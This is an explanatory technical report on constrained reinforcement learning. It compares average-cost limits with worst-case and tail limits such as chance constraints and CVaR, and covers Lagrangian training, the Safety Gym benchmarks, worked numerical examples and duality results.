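# Reward and worst-case cost in constrained reinforcement learning

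## The constrained reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which may control a robot or write text, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures the damage or danger the agent causes. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Most of the research uses simulated robots, where a collision hurts nobody, and a newer, smaller part uses language models. The limit usually applies to the average cost, which can stay low even when a few runs go very badly. Preventing those runs without giving up the reward is a harder problem, which researchers have only partly solved.

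### A robot among hazards

In one example problem, a small robot drives on a flat floor marked with a goal and several circular hazard zones. At each time step, the robot's sensors report its state, s, and it takes an action, a, by turning or pushing itself forwards or backwards. The policy, π, is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The robot gets a small reward for moving towards the goal and a larger one for entering it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Each step inside a hazard zone adds 1 to the cost. The zones are only marks on the floor, so the robot can drive through them.

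An episode is one full run of the task, here 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward over the episode. The episodic cost is the total cost over the episode, which the simulator counts separately from reward. The budget, d, is the limit on episodic cost. With d = 25, the robot can be in hazard zones for at most 25 of its 1,000 steps.

Both totals vary between episodes, even under a single policy, because the simulator draws a new layout for every episode and the policy may choose actions at random. Whoever sets a budget therefore has to decide which statistic of the cost distribution it applies to.

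### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual choice is the mean. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task like the robot's. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost function and a budget. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π and C(π) for its expected episodic cost. The problem is then:

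maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) state a more general version with several cost functions, each with its own limit. They also discount the future, so that reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) use undiscounted totals instead in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers often use both conventions together. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) train on discounted totals and evaluate on undiscounted ones. The difference matters because at γ = 0.99, a common setting, a violation 500 steps ahead carries less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

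Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven kinds of limit, including limits on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state and limits that must hold at every step. Their table lists over twenty methods under the expected-cost constraint and at most eight under any other. They attribute its popularity to convenient algebra. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, so the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore handle both at once, once the weight is chosen.

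### Why cost stays separate from reward

A designer could drop the constraint and pick that weight by hand, rewarding the agent with r − wc at each step, where r is the reward, c the cost and w a fixed number. Ray and colleagues object that no one can tell before training which w will produce the desired level of safety. If w is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Even a weight that yields a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training.

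OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

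The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward, while the meaning of a budget, such as 25 violations, does not. For a controller with a fixed weight, Tetteh and Fleming used values of 0.06 to 0.15 on navigation tasks and 20 to 30 on running tasks, because rewards run to tens in navigation and thousands in running.

Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent that satisfies its constraint. Ray and colleagues answer that people can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do reward functions, and that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward would. This may make the cost function easier to get right, but the constraint still protects only against what the cost function counts.

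### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is to let training find the weight. The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a penalty:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Each unit of cost lowers L by the multiplier λ. The method scores each policy by the smallest L that any allowed λ can give it, then looks for the policy with the highest score. If a policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, so raising λ always lowers L, and the score has no lower bound. If a policy is within budget, L is smallest when λ is zero, and the score is R(π). The policy with the highest score is therefore the best feasible policy, which is the solution to the original problem.

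No one computes this exactly for a neural network. Training goes round a loop instead:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics, which are learned predictors. The reward critic estimates the future reward that follows from a state and action, and the cost critic estimates the future cost.
3. Update the policy. For each recorded action, the critics help to estimate how much more reward, and how much more cost, it leads to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. These differences are called advantages. The update makes an action more likely when its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage is positive.
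4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the average episodic cost in recent episodes and η is a step size.

The critics matter because actions have delayed consequences. Turning towards a hazard zone incurs no cost until some steps later, and the cost critic lets training assign that cost to the turn. Training can update the multiplier from the episode totals, without such predictions.

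Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.01, and the last batch has an average cost of 45 against a budget of 25. An action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 5 scores 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so the update makes it more likely. The multiplier then rises by 0.01 × (45 − 25) = 0.2, to 0.7. At the next update, the same action scores 3 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 and becomes less likely. Once the average cost falls below 25, λ starts to fall.

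This back-and-forth can overshoot. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start the multiplier at 0.001 in most of their single-agent runs and report that the method is sensitive to such choices. A high starting value makes exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task, and a low one delays safe behaviour. A large step size makes cost swing above and below the budget, while a small one slows training. They found that a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and its rate of change reduces the swings. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, the method still does not guarantee that the final policy meets even the limit on mean cost.

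### Five standard algorithms

Five algorithms recur as baselines. All of them constrain expected cost, and three are the Lagrangian loop built onto a well-known unconstrained method.

- PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes many gradient steps on each batch but keeps the new policy close to the old one.
- TRPO-Lagrangian adds it to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which sets an explicit cap on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the old policy and the new.
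- SAC-Lagrangian adds it to soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience from earlier policies and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- CPO, the constrained policy optimisation of Achiam and colleagues, does without a slowly adapting multiplier and solves a small constrained problem at every update.
- FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), finds the best constraint-satisfying update without regard to the network's form, then fits the network to it using ordinary gradients.

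At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return, subject to a predicted expected cost of at most d and a KL divergence from the current policy of at most δ. *CSPO* (2026), a recent paper on constrained algorithms, explains that CPO makes this problem tractable by treating reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic. These approximations can cause CPO to exceed the cost limit. Ray and colleagues found that it did so on virtually all of their tasks, while the Lagrangian methods more or less kept to the limit, the reverse of what the original CPO paper had reported.

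Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on what they call CPO's "worst-case constraint violation". The bound applies to expected cost after an update, not to the cost of the most expensive episodes. Expected cost can exceed d by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is also very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which Ji and colleagues use for CPO, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε, while an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of only 100.

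### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two related collections of simulated tasks. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. Episodes usually last 1,000 steps and the budget is usually 25.

In the navigation tasks, a robot moves through a cluttered area. "Point" is a simple robot that turns and drives on a plane, and "Car" steers with two independently driven wheels. The number at the end of a task's name gives its difficulty level, and level 2 has more things to avoid than level 1. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body with legs earns more reward the faster it runs, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step when its speed exceeds a threshold. The threshold applies to forward speed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and to speed in any horizontal direction for the four-legged Ant.

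The last two columns of the table give the results that Ji and colleagues obtained from PPO with no constraint.

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost | Mean return | Mean episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reaching a series of goals | Hazard zones | 26.3 | 48 |
| PointGoal2 | Reaching a series of goals | More hazard zones, fragile vases | 26.4 | 159 |
| PointButton1 | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving obstacles, wrong buttons | 26.1 | 151 |
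| CarButton1 | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving obstacles, wrong buttons | 15.7 | 399 |
| PointPush1 | Pushing a box to a series of goals | Hazard zones | 0.8 | 58 |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast | Speed above the threshold | 7,014 | 933 |
| Hopper | Running fast | Speed above the threshold | 2,378 | 543 |
| Ant | Running fast | Speed above the threshold | 5,900 | 944 |
| Walker2d | Running fast | Speed above the threshold | 6,312 | 900 |

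An agent that ignores cost exceeds the budget on every task, with a cost about twice the budget on PointGoal1 and almost 38 times the budget on Ant. Staying within the budget greatly reduces the return. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian cut the mean cost to zero, but the return fell to 3,025.

The two families differ in where cost comes from. A running robot can in principle hold its speed just under the threshold and incur no cost in any episode. A navigating robot faces a new layout each episode, and the direct route to a goal may cross a hazard. Ji and colleagues link this randomness to the strong oscillations they saw when training on navigation.

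Scores from the two collections are not strictly comparable either. By default, Safety Gym caps the cost at 1 per step, however many violations occur. Ji and colleagues thought this discarded information, and the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks add the cost signals together. A robot that touches a moving obstacle while standing in a hazard zone can therefore incur a cost of 2 in a single step.

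Both collections usually judge a policy by its mean episodic cost, which can hide episodes with very high cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. Because the mean is below the budget, a Lagrangian method would lower λ, and the next updates would accept more cost in exchange for more reward. A designer who cares about those ten episodes needs a different limit, and may have to give up some of the return to meet it.

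## What "worst-case cost" can mean

A designer who wants more than a low average cost can choose among several limits, most of which researchers have called "worst-case". A policy can easily meet one of these limits and badly violate another. In the comparison below, Z is the episodic cost, and its mean, E[Z], is the C(π) of the previous section.

### Limits on the total cost of an episode

The expected-cost constraint is E[Z] ≤ d. A chance constraint instead limits how often an episode may exceed the budget:

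P(Z > d) ≤ α.

The risk level, α, is the fraction of episodes that may exceed the budget. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, at most one episode in ten may cost more than 25. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the probability of exceeding the budget is an expected cost if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to an episode whose total exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider such a limit most useful when a task has a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. It is less useful when severity varies, because an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 900.

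The chance constraint can also be written as a limit on a quantile of cost, VaR_α(Z) ≤ d. This quantile, known in finance as value at risk (VaR), is the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α. For example, VaR-0.1 is the lowest cost that at least 90% of episodes stay within. In either form, the constraint does not depend on how far over d the worst episodes go.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on them. It is the average cost of the worst α fraction of episodes:

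CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Here q(u) is the lowest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. For 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the formula gives the average cost of the ten most costly episodes. The constraint is CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, and a policy that meets it is tail-safe at risk level α.

Chow and colleagues use an equivalent formula from the finance literature:

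CVaR_α(Z) = min over η of { η + E[max(Z − η, 0)] / α }.

Here η is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess above it, divided by α. The minimum occurs when η equals VaR_α. This version is convenient for training because it only requires estimating an ordinary average and adjusting one extra number.

A third formula, from *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), defines CVaR as the average of Z over episodes whose cost is at least VaR_α. This agrees with the integral for a continuous distribution, but it can give the wrong value when many episodes have exactly the same cost, as often happens when cost counts violations. The 90/10 policy from the end of the previous section costs 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the rest. Its VaR-0.1 is 0, so the third formula averages over every episode and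 gives 10, the plain mean. The integral gives 100, the average cost of the worst ten episodes.

The strictest limit on the total is the almost-sure constraint:

P(Z ≤ d) = 1.

No episode may exceed the budget, apart from events of probability zero.

Every limit except the one on the mean can make the right action depend on what happened earlier in the episode. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units should avoid a hazard zone that it could have crossed at the start without exceeding its limit. So *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on both the current state and information about the episode so far, and Chow and colleagues add the running cost to the state.

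Under a chance constraint, further cost makes no difference once an episode is over budget, and a controller may even do better by failing in some episodes. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) tests controllers that minimise an operating cost, the counterpart of maximising reward, subject to a limit on the chance of becoming unsafe. In one environment, the standard controller's operating cost averaged 16.38 in safe runs and 0.96 in unsafe ones, because it was using its permitted failures to avoid the operating cost of doing the task. When the objective counted performance in safe runs only, the average for unsafe runs rose to 6.85, and the average for safe runs hardly changed.

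### Limits for every step, state or model

A designer can also limit the cost of each step rather than the total cost. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the strictest form requires c_t ≤ ξ_t at every step t with probability 1, where c_t is the cost of that step and ξ_t is a threshold that may change over time.

An almost-sure limit on total cost is a special case. Let b_t be the budget left before step t, so that b_0 = d and b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t. If costs are never negative, the episode stays within d exactly when c_t ≤ b_t at every step. Wachi and colleagues prove this for discounted costs, where the remaining budget also grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step.

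A limit at every state restricts the cost still to come, wherever the agent happens to be. Writing Z_s for the future cost from state s, the version for means is:

E[Z_s] ≤ d for every state s that the policy visits.

The 90/10 policy shows how this differs from a limit on whole episodes. One floor layout in ten might always cost the robot 100 while the rest cost nothing, or every layout might carry a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100. The distribution of costs over episodes is the same in both cases. In the first case, though, the expected cost from a bad layout is 100, which breaks the limit at that starting state. In the second, the expected cost from every layout is 10, which is within the limit.

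Yang and colleagues limit CVaR at every state and action that the policy visits. Meeting this limit does not guarantee that CVaR across all episodes stays within the same budget. Suppose half of all episodes start in layout A, which always costs 24. The other half start in layout B, which costs 120 in one episode out of 50 and otherwise nothing. CVaR-0.1 is 24 from either layout, within a budget of 25. Among 1,000 episodes, however, the worst 100 consist of ten from B that cost 120 and 90 from A that cost 24, so their average is 33.6, which exceeds the budget.

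Averaging over starting states loosens the limit further. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compute CVaR for each starting state and then take the mean. They call this more conservative than taking the CVaR of the mean over starting states, but it is weaker than a CVaR limit over all episodes. If half the starting states always lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 40, the mean of the CVaRs is 20, but the average cost of the worst tenth of all episodes is 40.

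All these limits assume that the probabilities are right. A limit under the worst model in a set drops that assumption. The designer lists the models of the environment that seem possible, written 𝒫, and requires the chosen statistic to stay within budget under each of them. For CVaR, the condition is:

sup over P in 𝒫 of CVaR_α(Z under P) ≤ d,

where "sup" means the highest value that any model in the set gives, or comes arbitrarily close to giving.

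The limits therefore address two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which remains even when the designer knows every probability. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the environment, which shrinks as the agent collects data. Suppose a robot's policy costs 10 on a normal floor and 100 on a slippery one. If the designer knows that the floor is slippery in 1 per cent of episodes, only randomness remains, and CVaR-0.1 is 19. If the designer knows only that the figure is at most 5 per cent, CVaR-0.1 could be as high as 55. The policy therefore meets a CVaR limit of 25 if the figure is known to be 1 per cent, but not if the limit must hold for the worst model the designer considers possible.

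Neither safeguard replaces the other, because a CVaR limit computed from a wrong model may fail in practice, and a limit on the mean cost under every model still permits rare episodes with very high costs. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate randomness from ignorance by training several cost critics. The spread of costs that each critic predicts represents randomness, and the differences between the critics' predictions represent ignorance.

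### Which limits imply which

With the same budget, risk level and model, the main limits on the total form a chain:

Z ≤ d almost surely ⇒ CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d ⇒ both E[Z] ≤ d and P(Z > d) ≤ α.

If no episode costs more than d, no average of episodes can exceed d, so the almost-sure limit implies the CVaR limit at every risk level. The average cost of the worst α fraction of episodes is at least the average over all episodes, so a CVaR limit also caps the mean. VaR_α is the lowest cost in that worst fraction, so it cannot exceed the fraction's average. If CVaR_α is at most d, VaR_α is too, and at most a fraction α of episodes exceed the budget.

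None of the converse implications holds. The table lists the costs of five policies in each of 100 episodes, treating the frequencies as exact probabilities. The budget is 25 and α is 0.1.

| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | Share above 25 | CVaR-0.1 | Highest cost | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in all 100 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 | All four |
| 0 in 99, 250 in one | 2.5 | 1% | 25 | 250 | Mean, chance, CVaR |
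| 0 in 90, 100 in ten | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 | Mean, chance |
| 0 in 80, 30 in 20 | 6 | 20% | 30 | 30 | Mean |
| 0 in 90, 1,000 in ten | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Chance |

The 90/10 policy meets both the mean and chance limits but violates the CVaR limit. The policy with a single episode at 250 meets the CVaR limit, even though that episode costs ten times the budget. The mean can also misrank policies for a designer who cares about the tail. Of the four policies that meet the mean limit, the one with the highest mean is the only one that never exceeds the budget.

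At risk level α = 1, CVaR averages over every episode, so it equals the mean cost. As α falls, the average covers fewer and worse episodes, so CVaR rises or stays the same, and it approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches zero. A policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.05 therefore also meets that limit at α = 0.1, but a policy that meets it at 0.1 may exceed it at 0.05.

Some researchers replace a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint, because satisfying the second guarantees the first. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes the CVaR constraint as the tightest convex condition with this guarantee. Convexity means that a blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, which makes a good one easier to find. Chance constraints often lack this property. When a neural network makes the decisions, even the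 CVaR constraint is generally not convex in the network's parameters, so much of the computational advantage disappears.

The substitute is also stricter than the condition it replaces. McCarthy and colleagues describe training at a risk level of 0.05 as training the agent to meet the cost limit in 95 per cent of episodes. Their CVaR limit guarantees this, but it also excludes some policies that already achieve it. With a budget of 5, for example, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 96 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other four stays within budget in 96 per cent of episodes, but its CVaR-0.05 is 80.

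### What a limit on the mean guarantees

An expected-cost constraint does restrict the tail somewhat, as long as cost is never negative. Let p be the fraction of episodes that cost at least k times the budget. Those episodes alone add at least p × kd to the mean, and the others cannot subtract anything. If the mean is at most d, then p × kd ≤ d, and so:

P(Z ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k.

With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can reach 100, and at most one in ten can reach 250.

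The same reasoning bounds CVaR. The worst α fraction of episodes contributes α × CVaR_α(Z) to the mean, and the rest contribute zero or more. Therefore:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ E[Z] / α.

The minimisation formula gives the same bound. For non-negative cost, setting η = 0 gives exactly E[Z]/α, and the minimum over all η cannot be higher. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses the η = 0 step in a proof. The bound can fail if some costs are negative. For example, a policy with a cost of −100 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half has a mean cost of 0 but a CVaR-0.1 of 100.

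A mean cost of 25 thus guarantees only that CVaR-0.1 is at most 250. To guarantee a CVaR-0.1 of at most 25, a designer can set the expected-cost target at 2.5. Any method that reliably meets that target would also keep CVaR-0.1 within 25, without estimating the tail.

The drawback of the 2.5 target is that it assumes the worst possible distribution, in which all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. The 90/10 policy has this distribution, so it reaches the bound exactly (10/0.1 = 100). The policy that costs 20 in every episode never exceeds the budget, but the stricter target rules it out because its mean is eight times 2.5. If that policy also earns a high return, the designer loses that return without gaining any safety under the original requirement.

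The same problem arises when the requirement is to avoid unsafe states altogether. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ guarantees this, since any unsafe episode contains at least one such step. Fewer policies meet this stricter condition, so the best return under it is the same or lower.

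The loss is greatest when unsafe steps come in long runs. Suppose a robot enters a hazard zone in 1 per cent of episodes and then stays there for 100 steps. If δ = 0.1, the designer allows a 10 per cent chance of becoming unsafe, so the robot is well within the designer's limit. But its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, which is ten times the substitute limit of 0.1.

If an episode's total cost can only be 0 or 1, the mean cost equals the probability of a violation, so limiting one limits the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) defines cost this way, assigning a cost of 1 to the agent's first unsafe step and 0 to every other step in the episode. This suits failures that end a task, but it doesn't distinguish one step in a hazard zone from a hundred.

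### Conflicting names and symbols

Papers define α differently, so the symbol alone doesn't show which episodes a paper averages. In this report, and in Yang and colleagues, α is the fraction of episodes in the tail. Chow and colleagues treat it as a confidence level and divide by 1 − α in their formula, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent, but their text describes the result as the average of the worst α fraction. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the phrase "confidence level" for the fraction in the tail.

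McCarthy and colleagues switch between the two conventions from one equation to another, but their results show which one they used. On PointGoal1, the CVaR of their SAC-Lagrangian baseline is 25.4 at level 0.5 and 31.0 at level 0.25. If 0.25 meant the worst three-quarters, the second figure could not be higher than the first, so the levels must mean the worst half and the worst quarter. Another way to identify the convention is to check where the formula for CVaR gives the mean, which is at α = 1 if α is the tail fraction and at α = 0 if it is a confidence level.

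*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CVaR for a different constraint, E[max(Z − d, 0)] ≤ β. This limits the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget d, counting episodes within the budget as zero. Under the 90/10 policy, ten episodes in every hundred exceed the budget of 25 by 75 each, so the average excess is 7.5. Setting η = d in the minimisation formula shows that CVaR_α(Z) is at most d + β/α, which is 100 when β = 7.5 and α = 0.1. A limit on average excess therefore bounds CVaR, but the bound is above the budget unless β is zero, when the constraint becomes almost-sure.

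"Worst-case" has an even wider range of meanings. Jiang and colleagues use it for a limit that no episode may break. In *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023), "worst-case CVaR" means the highest CVaR under any distribution in a set, so it covers uncertainty about the distribution as well as randomness. Yang and colleagues named their algorithm Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, but the strictest risk level they set on the Safety Gym tasks was 0.5. McCarthy and colleagues likewise set out to minimise "worst-case costs" and, on their navigation tasks, report the averages of the worst half and the worst quarter.

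Limiting the average cost over the worst half of episodes (CVaR-0.5) is a mild requirement. When costs are non-negative, this average is at most twice the mean, and it can be low even if the worst few episodes have very high costs. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 125 in 10 of 100 episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR-0.5 of 25, so it meets a budget of 25 even though the worst tenth of its episodes average 125.

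## Why average and worst-case limits select different policies

### A smaller set of permitted policies

Because a CVaR limit also caps the mean, the policies that meet it are a subset of those that meet the expected-cost limit at the same budget. Write R_mean for the highest expected return among policies with E[Z] ≤ d, and R_CVaR for the highest among policies with CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d. The best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set, so:

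R_CVaR ≤ R_mean.

The argument holds only if both limits use the same cost function, budget and probabilities. Lowering α makes the risk level stricter and shrinks the subset further, so the best return stays the same or falls.

The two returns are equal when at least one of the best policies under the expected-cost limit is also tail-safe. This can happen when the budget is loose, because the policy the agent would choose without any constraint may then meet both limits. It can also happen when the best policy has the same cost in every episode, such as when the agent runs just below a speed threshold.

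The inequality compares the best policies that exist, and training may not find them. An unconstrained agent may use any policy, so its best possible return is at least as high as that of a constrained agent. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, compared a CVaR-constrained agent with unconstrained PPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the pushing task, the constrained agent earned 2.42 at zero cost, while PPO earned 0.93 at a cost of 38. PPO had evidently missed better policies, although each score is an average over only ten episodes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraint guided the agent towards good behaviour. On the other three tasks, the constrained agent earned less than PPO, including 2.6 against 24.3 on the button task.

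### A maze with a guarded short path

McCarthy and colleagues test their agents on GuardedMaze, a small grid task in which the two limits favour different routes. The agent starts in the lower left quarter and must reach a goal. It loses 1 point of reward at each of the first 32 steps and none after that. Reaching the goal earns 16 points and ends the episode. The short path crosses a block where a guard may be standing. At the start of each episode, the simulator either places the guard there or leaves the block empty, and the agent cannot see which. Crossing has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard. The long path always has a cost of 4, and it earns less reward because it takes more steps.

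The budget is 5 and the risk level is 0.05. McCarthy and colleagues use guard probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10. The returns in the table are based on illustrative lengths of 10 steps for the short path and 26 for the long path, and they exclude a 1-point bonus that encourages exploration.

| Behaviour | Mean cost, guard probability 0.15 | Mean cost, guard probability 0.10 | CVaR-0.05 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
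| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 | 6 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 | −10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | −32 |

At a guard probability of 0.15, the short path's mean cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7. The worst 5 per cent of episodes all contain a guard, so CVaR-0.05 is 20. At 0.10, the mean falls to 3.8, but CVaR-0.05 is still 20 because guards appear in more than 5 per cent of episodes. The expected-cost limit permits the short path at both probabilities, and the agent takes it because it earns more reward. The CVaR limit rules it out as a regular route and leaves the long path, which agents do not always find in training.

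*Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023) describes the usual complaint that expected cost favours a policy with a slightly lower mean over one with much lower variance. This fits the 0.10 version, where the short path has the lower mean cost. In the 0.15 version, the short path has both a higher mean cost and a higher tail cost, but it is still selected under the expected-cost limit because the limit only requires the mean to be within budget, and the policy with the highest reward is chosen from those that meet it.

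Always taking the short path meets the mean-cost limit but breaks the CVaR limit over a wide range of guard probabilities, from about 0.8 to 16.7 per cent. If the guard appears with probability p, the mean cost of this policy is 2 + 18p, which stays within the limit of 5 as long as p is at most 1/6. For p below 0.05, CVaR-0.05 is 2 + 360p, which exceeds 5 once p is above 1/120.

How much return the agent loses depends on what it can observe. If it could see the guard before choosing a path, it could take the short path when the way was clear and the long path otherwise, and no episode would cost more than 4. Compared with always taking the short path, it would lose 16 points in only 15 per cent of episodes, so its average loss would be 2.4 points instead of 16.

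The risk level also affects which policy is best. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, computed betting policies for a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with a 0.8 chance of winning. The gambler maximises the average of the worst α fraction of final outcomes. At α = 0.877, the best policy bets everything each time and ends with either 160 units or none. At α = 0.025, it never bets and keeps the 5 units. Even over the worst 72 per cent of outcomes, far more than the extreme tail, betting everything averaged 9.1 units, against 16.7 for the policy optimised at that level.

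### Mixing two acceptable policies

The limits also behave differently when an agent alternates between policies. Suppose policy A costs 25 in every episode, and policy B costs 50 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. A's CVaR-0.1 is 25. Of the worst tenth of B's episodes, half cost 50 and half cost nothing, so B's CVaR-0.1 is also 25, and both policies meet a budget of 25.

Now let the agent toss a fair coin before each episode and follow A or B throughout. The mixture costs 50 in 2.5 per cent of episodes, 25 in 50 per cent and nothing in the rest. Its CVaR-0.1 is:

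(0.025 × 50 + 0.075 × 25) / 0.1 = 31.25.

The mixture breaks a limit that both A and B meet. This cannot happen with an expected-cost limit. The mixture's mean cost is 13.75, halfway between A's 25 and B's 2.5.

The excess arises because the minimisation formula for CVaR uses a single trial threshold η for the whole mixture, while the best threshold is 25 for A alone and 0 for B alone. The best threshold for the mixture is 25, which gives 25 for A and 25 + 0.05 × 25 / 0.1 = 37.5 for B. The mixture's CVaR is the average of the two, 31.25.

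Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, prove the general result that the CVaR of a random mixture is at least the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts. They describe the coin toss as an additional source of risk. Switching to another measure from the standard family of convex risk measures would not solve the problem, because they show that the plain mean is essentially the only measure in that family under which a mixture is never riskier than the weighted average.

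In finance, the convexity of CVaR concerns averaging losses within each outcome. An investor who splits her money equally between two assets loses the average of the two losses in every outcome, and the CVaR of that average is at most the average of the two CVaRs. Following policy A in some episodes and policy B in others is a different operation, because it doesn't average their costs within an episode.

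Some limits on bad outcomes still hold when policies that meet them are mixed. If at most a tenth of episodes exceed the budget under each policy, at most a tenth exceed it under any mixture. The same is true when the limit is zero episodes.

### What mixing means for the Lagrangian method

Mixing matters for training because the guarantee behind the Lagrangian method depends on it. The exact method finds the lowest L(π, λ) for each policy before it compares policies. The training loop reverses that order, and in its ideal form it solves the dual problem:

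D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ).

Let P* be the best return of any policy within the limit. The dual's optimal value, D*, is never lower than P*, and D* − P* is the duality gap. The dual gives the correct best return only when this gap is zero. If it is positive, the multiplier that solves the dual may lead to policies that exceed the limit or stay below it.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for limits on expected discounted cost. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). For example, some policy has the average expected return and average expected cost of the best policies for budgets of 10 and 30. Its expected cost is at most 20, so the best return at a budget of 20 is at least the average of the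 best returns at 10 and 30. This makes the best return a concave function of the budget, and concavity together with Slater's condition gives a zero gap.

The averaged policy exists because expected return and expected cost depend only on a policy's occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues also show that restricting the policy to a sufficiently flexible neural network creates only a small duality gap.

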